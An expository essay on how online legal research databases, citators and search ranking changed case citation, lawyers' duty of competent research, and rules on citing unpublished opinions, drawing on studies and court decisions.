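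*Citation Stickiness* (Bennardo and Chew, 2019) studied 325 federal appeals. The opinions cited 7,552 cases, an average of about 23 each, and the parties' briefs cited 23,479, or about 72 per appeal. Slightly more than half of the cases the judges cited were not in the briefs. Lawyers and judges therefore disagree a good deal about relevant authority in the online era, which raises the question of whether they agreed more before it.

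Kirschenfeld and Chew compared appeals that the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Virginia, decided in 1957, 1987 and 2017. In 1957, judges were less likely to cite the cases that the parties had cited than in either of the later years. This does not fit well with Berring's account of the digest or Kuh's prediction, because both assume that print led researchers to similar cases.

The best available count is evidence against the idea that lawyers and judges have drifted apart, but it isn't decisive. The study covers one court in three years, and two lawyers can cite different cases for the same legal theory. Judges might also take more citations from a brief simply because a database lets them open each case in seconds. But agreement was already higher in 1987, when most small firms still had no computer research, so online searching can't easily explain the whole change.

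### Did judges cite more cases, or different ones?

Kuh reports that Hellyer (2005), in *Assessing the Influence of Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, analyzed 180 opinions of the California Supreme Court and found no sign that computer research had led the court to cite more cases, more out-of-state cases, more secondary or electronic sources, or recent cases more often. Hellyer was testing predictions he had collected from the literature. Many commentators had expected judges to cite more cases, newer ones, and ones from further away, because databases made it much easier to find another case to cite.

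Hellyer's study is useful evidence because he set out what others had predicted before testing it. With 180 opinions spread over several periods, he could have missed a small effect, and one state's highest court may cite cases differently from other courts. But he should have seen a large change of the kind Berring described, with strings of cases multiplying on every page.

Casey Fronk's *The Cost of Judicial Citation* (2010) examined string citations in the federal appeals courts. A string citation lists several cases in support of one statement of law, like the lists Justice Miller complained about in 1889. According to Krieger and Kuh, Fronk concluded that electronic research had caused a statistically significant fall in the number of unique cases cited this way. If that is right, easier searching did the opposite of what Berring expected, at least in judges' opinions. But Berring was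 also writing about lawyers' briefs, where the incentive to pile up authorities is stronger, and neither Hellyer nor Fronk measured citations in briefs.

Easier searching could plausibly shorten string citations. When authorities were hard to find, a long list saved readers work and showed that the writer had done the research. Once any reader could produce the same list in a minute, one or two good cases might be enough. That would fit Fronk's result, but so would a change in judicial style or pressure to write shorter opinions as caseloads grew.

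### Sources from outside the law

Lawyers once reasoned from a limited set of sources, partly because they had little else at hand in a law library. Frederick Schauer and Virginia Wise argued in *Legal Positivism as Legal Information* (1997) and *Nonlegal Information and the Delegalization of Law* (2000) that this limit had helped to make law a distinct activity. In their account, when newspapers, statistics and scientific articles become as easy to get as cases, judges begin to use them, and legal argument becomes more like other kinds of argument. They supported this with counts showing that the United States Supreme Court was citing more non-legal material in the 1990s.

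Ellie Margolis made a related argument in *Authority Without Borders* (2011), that online research changes what lawyers perceive as authority as well as what they can find. A treatise and a magazine look different on a shelf and are usually kept in different buildings, but online the same search box brings up both. In the early 1990s, a LEXIS subscription already gave access to NEXIS, its database of news and other non-legal material. Berring thought logging on to LEXIS was equivalent to walking into the Harvard Law Library in 1960, without the rare books but with a great deal of non-legal information added.

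Kuh describes a later comparison by Berring, between a volume of Supreme Court opinions beginning in October 1899 and the opinions in a single issue of a legal weekly from June 29, 1999. The later opinions were longer and more convoluted, and more often cited sources other than cases and statutes. The comparison is weak because the Court tends to release its most contested decisions at the end of June, and since 1899 it had also gained law clerks, word processors and control over most of its docket.

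Easy access can't be the only cause, because lawyers were using such sources long before computers. In 1908 Louis Brandeis defended an Oregon law limiting women's working hours with a brief that gave about two pages to legal argument and more than a hundred to reports on health and working conditions. Brandeis's team put a lot of work into finding the reports because they thought the facts would win the case.

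More recent figures have a similar problem of timing. Burnworth counted the Supreme Court's citations to legal scholarship from 2005 to 2023 and found a strong upward trend, steepest in the most recent years. Legal scholarship is about law, so this doesn't show that the boundary between legal and nonlegal sources is dissolving. The justices had also had online databases for decades before the steepest increases, so changes in the Court's membership or in the kinds of question it takes seem more likely to explain them than online access does. Schauer and Wise were probably right that the Supreme Court's sources had widened. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly that the sources widened at about the same time as online research spread.

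### The Wikipedia experiment

Every citation count so far has this weakness, because we can't observe how citations would have changed in the 1990s without databases. Neil Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues avoided it in *Trial by Internet* (2022) by changing what was available online and observing what judges did.

The researchers chose Ireland, where courts follow precedent much as American and English courts do, but Wikipedia had very few articles on its Supreme Court's decisions. Law students wrote more than 150 new ones. The researchers published a randomly chosen half and kept the rest offline for comparison. Because the selection was random, a later difference in citations between the two groups could be attributed to Wikipedia rather than to the importance of the cases.

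Citations to decisions with a published article rose by more than 20 percent. The increase came mainly from the High Court, whose judges must follow the Supreme Court and have heavy workloads. It was largely absent in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. It was also stronger when a judge cited a decision to support an argument. The researchers then compared the wording of the judgments with that of the articles and found signs that the articles had influenced how judges described the cases.

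No court treats Wikipedia as legal authority, but the decisions it described were binding on High Court judges. Its anonymous summaries affected which of those decisions the judges cited, and probably some of the language they used to explain them. Berring had made a similar claim about West's headnotes, with much weaker evidence. The Wikipedia evidence doesn't show that any case came out differently, and the influence may have reached the judges through the lawyers' written arguments.

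If how easily a source can be found affects whether it is cited, lawyers should cite hard-to-find sources less often. Kuh gives *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) as a possible example. The Supreme Court struck down the death penalty for raping a child, and neither the justices nor the lawyers on either side had noticed that military law allowed it. A blogger pointed this out within days. Louisiana asked for a rehearing, but the Court refused, adding a note that the military penalty did not affect its reasoning.

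Kuh suggested that researchers may have come to depend on a database called "All Federal Cases", which left out military cases despite its name. That may partly explain why everyone missed a 2006 statute and a 2007 executive order. But researchers might not have found either one even with a complete collection of cases, and they could have overlooked both as easily in a library.

### Did online access narrow science?

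Scientists went online at about the same time as lawyers, and they cite far more, which makes statistical work easier. For *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans used a database of 34 million articles to compare what scholars cited as more issues of the journals in their field became available online. Evans found that they cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer journals and articles, rather than ranging more widely as one might expect.

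Evans's explanation resembles the worry about lost browsing in law libraries. A scientist leafing through a bound volume comes across work that nobody would have searched for. Online, search tools and links lead quickly to the articles that everyone else is citing, so a field may reach agreement sooner and build on a smaller range of ideas. Kuh had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about lawyers in the same year, expecting each searcher's choice of words to send people in different directions.

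Other researchers soon disputed the finding. In *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009), Vincent Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault found that citations had been spreading over a larger share of papers and that fewer papers went uncited. In 2014 a team at Google Scholar reported in *On the Shoulders of Giants* that 36 percent of citations in 2013 were to articles at least ten years old, a share that had grown by 28 percent since 1990. Google had an interest in showing that its product helped people find old papers, but the trend matches what Larivière's group had found.

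Evans tried to isolate the effect of putting particular journals online, while his critics measured the overall trend. Online access could have narrowed citation a little while something else, such as longer reference lists, widened it more. But the strong version of Evans's claim, that science as a whole was drawing on a smaller and newer literature, does not fit the later figures.

In a small test of the same idea in legal scholarship, M. Sara Lowe and Karen Wallace studied HeinOnline, a database that put the full text of old law journals online. They found in 2011 that access had not led people to cite the older articles more often, according to Krieger and Kuh. So online access did not clearly push law professors towards old work or away from it, perhaps because they already knew which old articles they wanted.

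### Weaker arguments and shallower reasoning

No one has directly tested Kuh's other prediction, that lawyers would press more marginal arguments. Krieger and Kuh wanted to but lacked the money. Their transcripts do contain a hint of support. Some of the online students found the large body of case law on landlords whose tenants are attacked by outsiders, and had trouble deciding whether it was relevant to their client, who had not been attacked. The print students, who spent most of their time in secondary sources, rarely strayed that far from leases. But these students were working under a time limit, and a practicing lawyer would have a chance to drop a bad theory before filing.

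There is only slightly more evidence for the related fear that computers make legal reasoning shallower. Elizabeth McKenzie and Susan Vaughn compared briefs in Massachusetts cases that raised new legal questions. According to Kuh, they found that 56 percent of the briefs from 1956–65 reasoned by analogy, against 48 percent of those from 1993–2003. A change in the mix of cases could explain a drop of that size over four decades. A brief without an analogy also isn't obviously worse, since a lawyer who finds a case directly on point has less need for an analogy.

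A proper test of Kuh's prediction would give practicing lawyers the same problem, assign them research tools at random, and ask experienced judges to rate their arguments without knowing which tool each lawyer had used. Kuh worried that courts might waste time on hopeless claims, but also that they might punish lawyers for thoughtful attempts to extend the law. Rating the arguments would be the difficult part, because the two can look much the same until a court accepts one of them.

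## How rules on competence and citation followed the tools

A lawyer who uses a new research tool has an advantage over lawyers who don't. Once most lawyers use it, a lawyer who doesn't may have to explain why to a judge, or to a jury in a malpractice suit.

### The duty to look

In February 1967 Rosemary Smith hired a California lawyer, Jerome Lewis, to handle her divorce from a general in the state's National Guard. The general's pensions were the couple's only significant asset. California treats most of what either spouse earns during a marriage as community property, which the two share equally if they divorce, but Lewis assumed that the pensions belonged to the husband alone. He did no research on the point and filed the divorce papers three days later without mentioning the pensions. After the divorce Smith asked him to look into the question. He found a 1941 decision that suggested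 he was wrong, but by then it was too late to reopen the case.

Smith sued Lewis, a jury awarded her $100,000, and the state supreme court upheld the award in *Smith v. Lewis* (Mosk, 1975). Lewis argued that the law had been uncertain and that well-informed lawyers could have disagreed about it. Mosk accepted this argument for the federal pension but not for the state pension, which made up most of the money. He wrote that a lawyer is not liable for guessing wrong on a debatable question, but must know the elementary rules and find any others that "may readily be found by standard research techniques". Even where the law is unsettled, a lawyer must do enough research to make an informed choice.

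To show how easily Lewis could have found the law, Mosk listed books that lawyers routinely consulted, including legal encyclopedias, a summary of California law, and a family law handbook that Lewis admitted knowing. He added in a footnote that a court may count a lawyer's failure to consult familiar encyclopedias as evidence of incompetence. None of these books could bind a court. But courts judge negligence by comparing a lawyer with ordinary lawyers, so once most lawyers consult a convenient book, the others can be at fault for ignoring it, even though no rule has changed.

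Two justices dissented. Justice Clark pointed out that before 1967, every spouse who sought a share of an employee's pension in a reported California case had lost. A diligent lawyer might have read all the cases and still decided to bargain for more alimony, so Lewis's neglect may have cost Smith nothing. Clark also noted that the majority, which faulted Lewis for failing to research the law, had not mentioned the statute that created one of the pensions.

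Ten years later, in *Aloy v. Mash* (1985), the California Supreme Court applied the same rule to a lawyer who had not claimed a husband's military pension in a 1970s divorce. The United States Supreme Court had since ruled that federal law barred dividing such pensions in a divorce, so the lawyer turned out to be right. The majority still let the client's suit go forward. In dissent, Justice Reynoso wrote that he knew of no other case suggesting that a lawyer could be liable for correct advice. The result is odd, but it follows from *Smith v. Lewis*, which required lawyers to research a question before answering it but not to answer it correctly.

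### Lawyers who didn't run a citator

Generations of lawyers learned to Shepardize their cases routinely. *Surfin' Safari* (Margolis, 2007) collects decisions, three of them from 1986, in which judges rebuked or punished lawyers who hadn't done so.

In *Glassalum Engineering v. Ontario*, a Florida appeals court found that one side had relied on a superseded case and that neither side had cited the controlling decision, which Shepardizing would quickly have turned up. The court scolded both lawyers and warned that hiding the case on purpose would have been far worse. In *Cimino v. Yale University*, a federal judge in Connecticut could not tell whether "sloppy research or warped advocacy tactics" explained some missing authorities, and admonished the lawyers that diligent research includes Shepardizing. In *Pravic v. U.S. Industries*, a Michigan federal court sanctioned a lawyer for relying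 on another lawyer's memorandum when he should at least have verified the reasoning of the cases it cited and Shepardized them. LawNext's *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases* (2025) describes how a judge applied much the same principle that year to lawyers who had signed motions citing cases that an AI had made up.

Once citators went online, judges had even less patience with lawyers who failed to check their citations. An Illinois federal judge wrote in *Gosnell v. Rentokil* (1997) that failing to Shepardize every cited case was "really inexcusable", since Westlaw and LEXIS had made it so much simpler. A year later, the Utah Supreme Court observed that Shepardizing took minutes. In *Salahuddin v. Coughlin* (1998), a New York federal judge listed three ways a lawyer could have found a missing case, any one of which would apparently have been enough: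 Shepardizing a related case, following West's key numbers, or running almost any sensible word search.

Penalties for poor research were usually mild. Some courts referred lawyers to disciplinary authorities, as the Seventh Circuit did in 1990 over a brief that relied on an overruled case. More often, the judge only complained in a published opinion. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, which most states have adopted in some form, requires the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" to represent a client. But after what she called extensive research, Margolis found no case in which a court had held a lawyer incompetent for poor research alone.

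*Ethical Obligations* (Bast and Harrell, 2004) describes a lawyer's failure to do research in *Baldayaque v. United States* (2003). The lawyer, Weinstein, told a prisoner's wife without doing any research that the time for challenging her husband's sentence had run out, when almost fourteen months remained. Weinstein also filed a motion that cited no legal authority. The appeals court found that Weinstein had violated Connecticut's version of Rule 1.1, but it was deciding whether the prisoner could file late, not whether to discipline the lawyer.

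Judges also disagreed about how far they could punish an honest failure to find a case. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. Litigation & Trial, a lawyer's blog, quotes a 2003 opinion by the Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, noting that some appeals courts had refused to impose sanctions when a lawyer simply failed to discover contrary precedents. The lawyer in that case, however, had found the opinions and cut out the parts that hurt her argument when she quoted them.

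### Did competence require a computer?

Whether lawyers had to use LEXIS or Westlaw was less clear. An old edition of Shepard's was no excuse for missing a case, since a firm could buy the next one or use a library's. A database subscription in the 1980s cost much more. Simon Chester asked in the title of a 1991 article, listed in York University's bibliography *Ethics and Negligence in Legal Research*, whether reasonable competence required computer research. Articles with similar questions in their titles appeared through the 1990s.

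Folensbee-Moore (1997), in *Ethical Concerns in Doing Legal Research*, thought that a lawyer who used only books was running a growing risk. She was a law firm librarian who taught courses on the internet and openly promoted it. Her best argument was that printed sources were out of date. Most were at least three to six months behind, and printed Shepard's was four to six months behind, while Westlaw and LEXIS could be current to within about a week. A lawyer with only the books could therefore follow every step of the older routine and still cite a case that a court had overruled months earlier.

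She also noticed that in 1993 West had added a key number, "research and knowledge of law", for complaints about lawyers' poor research. It listed four cases on inadequate research and two that specifically discussed a failure to use Westlaw or LEXIS, a small total for a country with so many lawyers. Critics of the digest had argued that new kinds of claim went without a heading at first, and this one had gone without for at least eighteen years after *Smith v. Lewis*.

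The court in *Massey v. Prince George's County* (1996) went further than most. The defendants had failed to cite an adverse decision from the appeals court whose rulings bound the judge. According to Margolis, the judge treated this as a research failure and listed the Westlaw search terms that would have found the case. He imposed no sanction, reasoning that a published opinion about the lapse was enough. Still, he assumed that a competent lawyer would have had Westlaw or an equally good way to find the decision.

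The STAIRS study suggests some caution about this kind of proof. A judge who already has a case in hand can easily choose words that retrieve it, while the study's searchers had to guess the words. Search terms that work in hindsight show only that the case was in the database, and a reasonable search might still have missed it.

Ethics writers and insurers were more definite than the courts. *an obligation to use computer research* (2003), a blog post, summarized an article by Diane Karpman, a California ethics expert. She argued that lawyers would be liable for missing what other lawyers could find, not for avoiding the technology itself, and wondered whether a lawyer who billed for slow research in books might be charging too much. LMICK, a malpractice insurer, told Kentucky lawyers in *The Risk Manager, Winter 2005* (2005) that computer skills were no longer "nice to have" and that failing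 to do research by computer could lead to a claim. Law Journal Newsletters (2013) concluded that, after nearly fifteen years of widespread internet use, some failures to use it would probably be malpractice. Tjaden, in *Legal Research and Writing Malpractice*, was less sure how far Canadian courts would go in requiring online research. These are mostly predictions, and insurers have good reason to warn customers even about lawsuits that may never be filed.

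Margolis argued in 2007 that even Westlaw and LEXIS were no longer enough for competent research. She measured competence both by the techniques that were standard in practice and by the sources judges used to support their decisions. Since judges were citing material from the open web, she concluded that lawyers had to search there too. Measuring competence by judges' sources is demanding, because a judge who cites a government website or a news report may have used sources most lawyers would not think to look for.

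In 2012 the American Bar Association amended its official comment on Rule 1.1 of the Model Rules. The comment had told lawyers to keep up with "changes in the law and its practice", and the amendment added "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The commission that proposed the change described it as a reminder that imposed no new obligation, and comments to the Model Rules only guide interpretation. The new words cover email security as much as research, and they name no tool. They don't tell a lawyer whether to subscribe to Westlaw, but they make it harder to defend never having considered the question.

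### Opinions that lawyers could find but not cite

Databases unsettled the rules on which decisions count as law by making it easy to find opinions that courts had tried to keep out of circulation.

In 1964 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended that appeals courts publish only opinions of general value as precedent, and the courts adopted plans to do this over the following years. As Kuh explains, their reasons reflected the reliance on printed books. Fewer published opinions meant fewer volumes to buy, shelve and search. An unpublished opinion usually reached only the parties and the judges, but the government appeared in so many cases that it could build up a private collection. Many courts therefore also barred lawyers from citing unpublished opinions, to keep the government from gaining an unfair advantage.

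LEXIS and Westlaw made many of these opinions as easy to find as any others. In 2001 West began printing unpublished federal appeals opinions in bound volumes, the *Federal Appendix*. Lawyers looked for helpful unpublished decisions and often cited them despite the rules. Some complained that judges were using these decisions to settle new questions of law. Kuh suggests that judges may also have put more reasoning into opinions they knew would have a wide audience.

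*Anastasoff v. United States* (2000) tested whether a court could refuse to treat some of its past decisions as precedent. Faye Anastasoff had mailed a claim for a tax refund just before a three-year deadline, and it arrived a day late. She argued that the mailing date should count. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, had rejected the same argument in an unpublished 1992 opinion. Under the court's rules, unpublished opinions were not precedent, so Anastasoff asked the judges to ignore the 1992 decision.

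Judge Richard Arnold rejected a rule that let judges choose which of their decisions would bind them. He reasoned that the Constitution gives federal courts only "judicial power", which the founders understood to include a duty to follow earlier decisions, and that the rule gave judges more power than that. He accepted that courts did not have to print every opinion and could overrule a decision if they gave their reasons. If judges had too many cases to treat each one as precedent, he argued, the country should appoint more judges or the judges should take more time.

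His ruling lasted only a few months. The government paid Anastasoff's refund, which left nothing to decide, and in December 2000 the full court vacated the opinion. It no longer bound anyone, though lawyers could still quote its reasoning.

The lawyer in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001) had cited an unpublished decision despite a rule against it. Kozinski also gave a practical argument against treating every decision as binding, which was that deciding a dispute is a different job from writing a rule for future ones. An unpublished decision is written for people who already know the facts, so it can leave most of them out. A precedent has to state the facts that matter and use words that will work in cases nobody has thought of yet. Three judges may also agree on who should win without agreeing on every sentence of an explanation. If every decision were binding, Kozinski argued, judges would either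 spend much less time on difficult cases or produce many careless precedents. He upheld the ban on citation but declined to punish the lawyer, who had challenged it in good faith.

Online access largely removed the problems of shelf space and private collections that had been used to justify these rules, but Kozinski's point about careless wording would hold even if every lawyer could read every opinion for free. Arnold's view didn't depend on databases, since he thought judges of the founding era had followed decisions nobody had printed. But without online databases, far fewer lawyers would have found the decisions that started the argument.

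Testimony at hearings on a proposed national rule cast some doubt on Kozinski's argument about workload. A witness cited a study that found no correlation between a federal appeals court's caseload per judge and the share of opinions it published. Another study found that over two years some active judges published as many as 120 opinions and others as few as 20. The witness concluded that judges could publish more, though the figures don't show how difficult each judge's cases were.

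The committee responsible for the federal appeals rules reported that no subject in six years had drawn more letters than this proposal. Supporters of citation repeatedly pointed to Westlaw, LEXIS and a 2002 law that required federal courts to put their opinions online. Judge Myron Bright, who was 85, testified that he had just come back from computer school, where he was not the only older judge.

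Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1 took effect in December 2006. Under it, federal appeals courts can't bar lawyers from citing a federal opinion issued in 2007 or later just because a court labeled it unpublished. If the opinion isn't in a publicly accessible database, the lawyer has to supply a copy. Courts can still decide which opinions to label unpublished and how much weight to give them. The rule doesn't apply to state courts, which have their own citation rules.

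A federal appeals court may therefore read its own unpublished decision on identical facts, find it unconvincing and rule the other way. The rule settled Kozinski's case in favor of lawyers who want to cite such opinions, but did not change *Hart*'s answer to Arnold's larger question of whether a court must follow its own decision. In practice, unpublished opinions became persuasive authority. Thorough research also became a bigger job, since a lawyer with no binding case could now look through thousands more opinions for a useful one.

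### How long the rules took

The delay between a tool and a rule depends a good deal on which dates one chooses. These are reasonable ones:

| Tool | Approximate start | Rule or ruling | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard's with letters for later treatment | 1903 | Courts rebuke or sanction lawyers for not Shepardizing, 1986 | 83 |
| Full-text search of cases | 1973, when LEXIS opened | The *Massey* judge names Westlaw search terms, 1996 | 23 |
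| The same databases, as a source of unpublished opinions | 1973 | Rule 32.1, 2006 | 33 |
| The internet in ordinary practice | About 1998, counting back from Law Journal Newsletters' estimate | Technology comment to Rule 1.1, 2012 | 14 |

The first gap is probably too long. Margolis chose her cases as illustrations and was not looking for the earliest, and Rule 11 became a serious threat to careless lawyers only after a revision in 1983. Judges also expected lawyers to use citators long before they wrote opinions saying so, as Jerry Giesler learned in chambers. The gap for databases is shorter if it is measured from when lawyers widely used them rather than from when LEXIS opened. In 1989 most small firms still had no computer research, and the *Massey* opinion came only seven years later.

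The figures are not enough to calculate a precise rate, but they suggest that courts usually waited until a tool was common before they blamed lawyers for not using it. This is to be expected under *Smith v. Lewis*, because its standard depends on what other lawyers do. Rule 32.1 took a committee and years of public argument because existing rules forbade what lawyers wanted to do.

### Who can afford the standard

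If competence depends on the tools most lawyers have, lawyers without them may do worse research and then face liability for it. Folensbee-Moore thought the internet had mostly solved this, since a lawyer needed only a computer, a modem and a phone line. Peter Krakaur, who ran a website on legal ethics, replied that the extra $100 or $200 for a modem and the monthly phone charges were trivial for a large firm but not for some solo lawyers, small firms, local governments and legal services organizations. He was excited about the internet too, but didn't want access to become a condition of being an ethical lawyer.

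The law allowed for some of this. The jury in *Smith v. Lewis* heard that a lawyer must match others practicing "in the same or similar locality and under similar circumstances", and a country lawyer in 1980 could reasonably say that nobody nearby had LEXIS. That protection weakened as prices fell and neighbors subscribed, leaving the last lawyers without a database at risk. But a client can fairly answer that a lawyer's small office doesn't reduce the harm done by poor research. Rosemary Smith lost her share of a pension because her lawyer didn't look up the law.

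The reported cases also support Krakaur's fear less than one might expect. Lewis could have found his answer in a handbook he already knew, and the lawyers in *Glassalum* could have checked a volume of Shepard's. Judges mostly punished people who had skipped inexpensive research. But published opinions are a poor record of pressure on small firms because they omit lawyers who bought subscriptions they could barely afford or settled with a client before any court ruled.

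The old ban on citing unpublished opinions had partly protected people who couldn't match the government's private collection of them. Public defenders opposed a proposal to let lawyers cite these opinions in the Ninth Circuit, and one law professor reportedly said the defenders "must be scared of computer research". Judge Diane Wood told the committee that anyone with the skill could read every appeals court opinion free online, at a public library if necessary. But free copies don't come with a commercial citator, and somebody still has to spend hours reading them.

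Public defenders and other lawyers for poor clients get no allowance for this. In *Walder v. State* (2002), a Texas appeals court ordered a court-appointed lawyer to rewrite an inadequate brief or face referral to the state bar. It told him which courts' decisions to cite and instructed him to check the later history of every case. The court held that a lawyer owes a client the same duty whether or not the client is paying.

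## Ranked results and warning flags, from the 1990s to 2022

The Texas court that ordered a court-appointed lawyer to redo a brief expected him to find the right cases and check how later courts had treated them. When it ruled in 2002, software was already replacing some of the lawyer's judgment in both tasks. Search programs had begun to determine which cases a lawyer saw first, and online citators summarized a case's later history in one colored symbol.

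### How a ranking is built

A Boolean search returns every opinion that matches the query, and the lawyer has to work out which ones are worth reading. In 1992 West added searching in ordinary English, called WIN for "Westlaw Is Natural", according to UNC Law Library's *From Westlaw to Westlaw Advantage* (2025). Almost any English sentence shares some words with thousands of opinions, so this kind of search is useful only if the program puts the best ones near the top.

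Lawyers still had to choose a database before they could search. Jones (2009), in *Not Just Key Numbers and Keywords Anymore*, compared them to animals following a scent towards the richest patch of food. On a screen, the scent is the wording of links that suggests they lead to something useful. Both Westlaw and LexisNexis, the company behind LEXIS, encouraged users to browse for a database and then search it. Jones pointed out that this let the companies steer customers towards some databases and away from others, and that a company that charges by usage may profit from a badly planned search. She evaluated the design of the screens but did not watch lawyers use them.

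WestlawNext replaced most of this in 2010 with a single search box like Google's. Some law librarians warned students that they might become addicted to it and lose their research skills, as one former student recalls in UConn Law Library's *Meet the new Westlaw, same as the old Westlaw?*

The exact ranking method is a trade secret. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart 2017) reconstructs the main steps from promotional material and an article by Qiang Lu and Jack Conrad. The program drops very common words, adds variants of the others, and picks out legal phrases, citations and key numbers. It then collects a large set of opinions that might be relevant, to miss as few relevant ones as possible. Finally, it scores each opinion on what may be dozens of weighted features and sorts the opinions by score. The features draw on West's headnotes and key numbers, the citations between cases,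 and records of what earlier customers did with each document.

Suppose the warehouse worker's lawyer types "employee signed release after threat to fire relative". The table shows scores for the three invented opinions from the earlier full-text search. The points, out of ten, and the weights are also invented, and the real formula is much more complicated.

| | Matching words (weight 0.4) | Key number (0.3) | Later citations (0.2) | Earlier users (0.1) | Score |
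|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion A | 9 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Opinion B | 5 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Opinion C | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |

This search finds Opinion C, the brewery foreman case that the plain word search missed. It does so because a West classifier read the opinion and filed it under duress, so the search relies partly on the old printed index, although the user doesn't see this.

The order also depends on weights the lawyer can't see. A service without key numbers might give 0.4 each to words and citations and 0.2 to earlier users. Opinion B would then come first with 7.2 points, A would have 4.8, and C would drop to 1.2, behind perhaps hundreds of other cases. The last column could also reinforce itself, because people open the cases near the top, and each opening may help keep them there. Nobody outside the company can tell how strong this effect is in Westlaw.

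### Why a case on the third page may go unread

If opinion C ranks twenty-fifth, it is on the third page of a list with ten results per page. Mart cites a study of Google in which the first page received 92 percent of the traffic, and others in which people became less willing to look at later pages. Most of those people were not lawyers working on a client's case, and a careful lawyer may read further. But in Krieger and Kuh's timed experiment, the students who researched online opened fewer cases than they ran searches, which suggests that they often preferred trying new search terms to reading further.

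Lawyers can rarely read every result anyway. One of Mart's searches, limited to the same courts in each database, returned 25 cases in one and 1,730 in another. LexisNexis told law schools that it defined relevance as having the first five results include the document a user would expect to find. That goal makes sense for someone who knows roughly which case to expect, but it doesn't help much with finding a case nobody has thought of.

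Ranking therefore changed how lawyers decided when to stop reading. A lawyer with sixty Boolean results could finish by reading all sixty, even if other search words would have found more. A ranked list usually becomes less useful further down, with no clear place to stop. Stopping after the first page seems reasonable if the program has put the best cases there, but the lawyer can't check that without reading the later pages.

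### The same search in six databases

Mart began with a search for "right to receive information", a small but well-defined idea in constitutional law. In 2013 she ran it in four databases and compared the top ten results from each. Of the 40 results, 28 appeared in only one database, and no case appeared in all four. When she repeated the search in 2016, only three of the ten LexisNexis results were the same, although all seven new ones had been in the database in 2013. Google Scholar, Google's free research service, returned the same ten cases in a different order.

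She then ran fifty searches in each of six services and collected the top ten results from every search, 3,000 in all. Because she limited each search to the published opinions of particular federal courts, the services were searching almost identical sets of documents. On average, 40 percent of the cases appeared in only one service's top ten, and about 7 percent appeared in all six.

Research assistants judged relevance by a generous standard, counting any case that a lawyer would probably set aside for a closer look:

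| Database | Relevant cases in the top ten | Relevant cases in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| Lexis Advance | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| Fastcase | 44.7% | 49.2% |
| Google Scholar | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Ravel | 40.5% | 43.8% |
| Casetext | 39.7% | 45.0% |

Mart could only speculate about why the two oldest services did best. They had the longest records of user behavior, and Westlaw also had its key numbers. In an earlier study by Mart, 61.7 percent of the cases found through key numbers were relevant, compared with 36.7 percent of those found through LexisNexis's largely computer-generated topics.

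These figures describe quick searches, and the assistants agreed only moderately about what was relevant. Mart also acknowledged that a list with only two relevant cases could be the best if those two were the most important in the field. Lawyers may also find everything they need even when the databases' results don't overlap. If 300 cases support the same point, six databases can return six different sets of ten that are all good. The differences are dangerous when one case binds the judge and only some of the lists include it. Mart's study doesn't show how often that happens.

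The order of steps in a search could affect the results as much as the choice of database. For one Westlaw search, Mart's assistants got 2,920 cases when they chose the court first and 4 when they searched first and then filtered to the same court. The same search in Lexis Advance returned 338 cases either way.

Ranked results make it harder for courts to say what a competent search would have found. The judge in *Massey* listed Westlaw search terms that would have turned up the missing case. With a ranked search, the judge would also need to know how far down the list the case appeared on the day the lawyer searched. Mart's repeated search shows that a case's position can change in three years without any new decisions.

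Mart advised running several searches in several databases. But the best-performing databases were also the most expensive, and many lawyers subscribe to only one service. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) warned that these lawyers may take that service's list of results to be comprehensive.

### A case's history in one color

Westlaw introduced a citator, KeyCite, in 1997, and LexisNexis responded two years later with a new online Shepard's. LLRX's *New Shepard's vs. KeyCite* (1999) reported that lawyers could now search for a word within the citing cases and find citations in unpublished opinions and many more law review articles. LLRX's *The Great Citator Debate* (1999) reported that the new Shepard's also let users choose between "validation" and "full research". Lawyers who chose validation saw what had happened to the case on appeal and only the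 later citations that the editors had analyzed.

Both services also marked cases with colored symbols. KeyCite used red and yellow flags. Shepard's used a larger set, including red for the most serious warning, orange for a case that a later court had questioned, and yellow for caution. A printed Shepard's page had at least shown lawyers a column of citations, some marked with a letter. Lawyers now saw one symbol before any of the later cases.

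Suppose opinion A held that a threat to fire a relative can undo a release, and also let the jury hear some workplace gossip. Of the forty later opinions that cite it, twenty-five follow it on threats, fourteen mention it in passing, and one, from the same court, overrules it on the gossip. Shepard's classified a case like this as "overruled in part" and gave it the red symbol.

The warehouse worker's lawyer needs opinion A only for the point about threats, which is still good law. If the lawyer takes red to mean that the whole case is invalid, the worker loses her best authority. LexisNexis' comparison of the two citators, *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026), can reinforce that misreading because it defines a red symbol simply as "Case is no longer good law." To find out which part of the case survives, the lawyer has to read the one opinion that caused the warning.

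The services could also disagree about a real case. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) reports that Shepard's gave *Reed v. Reed*, a state court decision, a red symbol because a later court had overruled part of it. KeyCite recorded that a later court had declined to follow the case, but showed no flag. For *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a federal appeals decision, both services showed a yellow symbol and pointed to a trial court that had criticized the case or declined to follow it. Bad Law Bot, a simple program from their competitor Fastcase, searched for standard phrases that judges use and found an opinion noting that the same appeals court had later overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds". Judges use that phrase when the overruled point is different from the one they are relying on.

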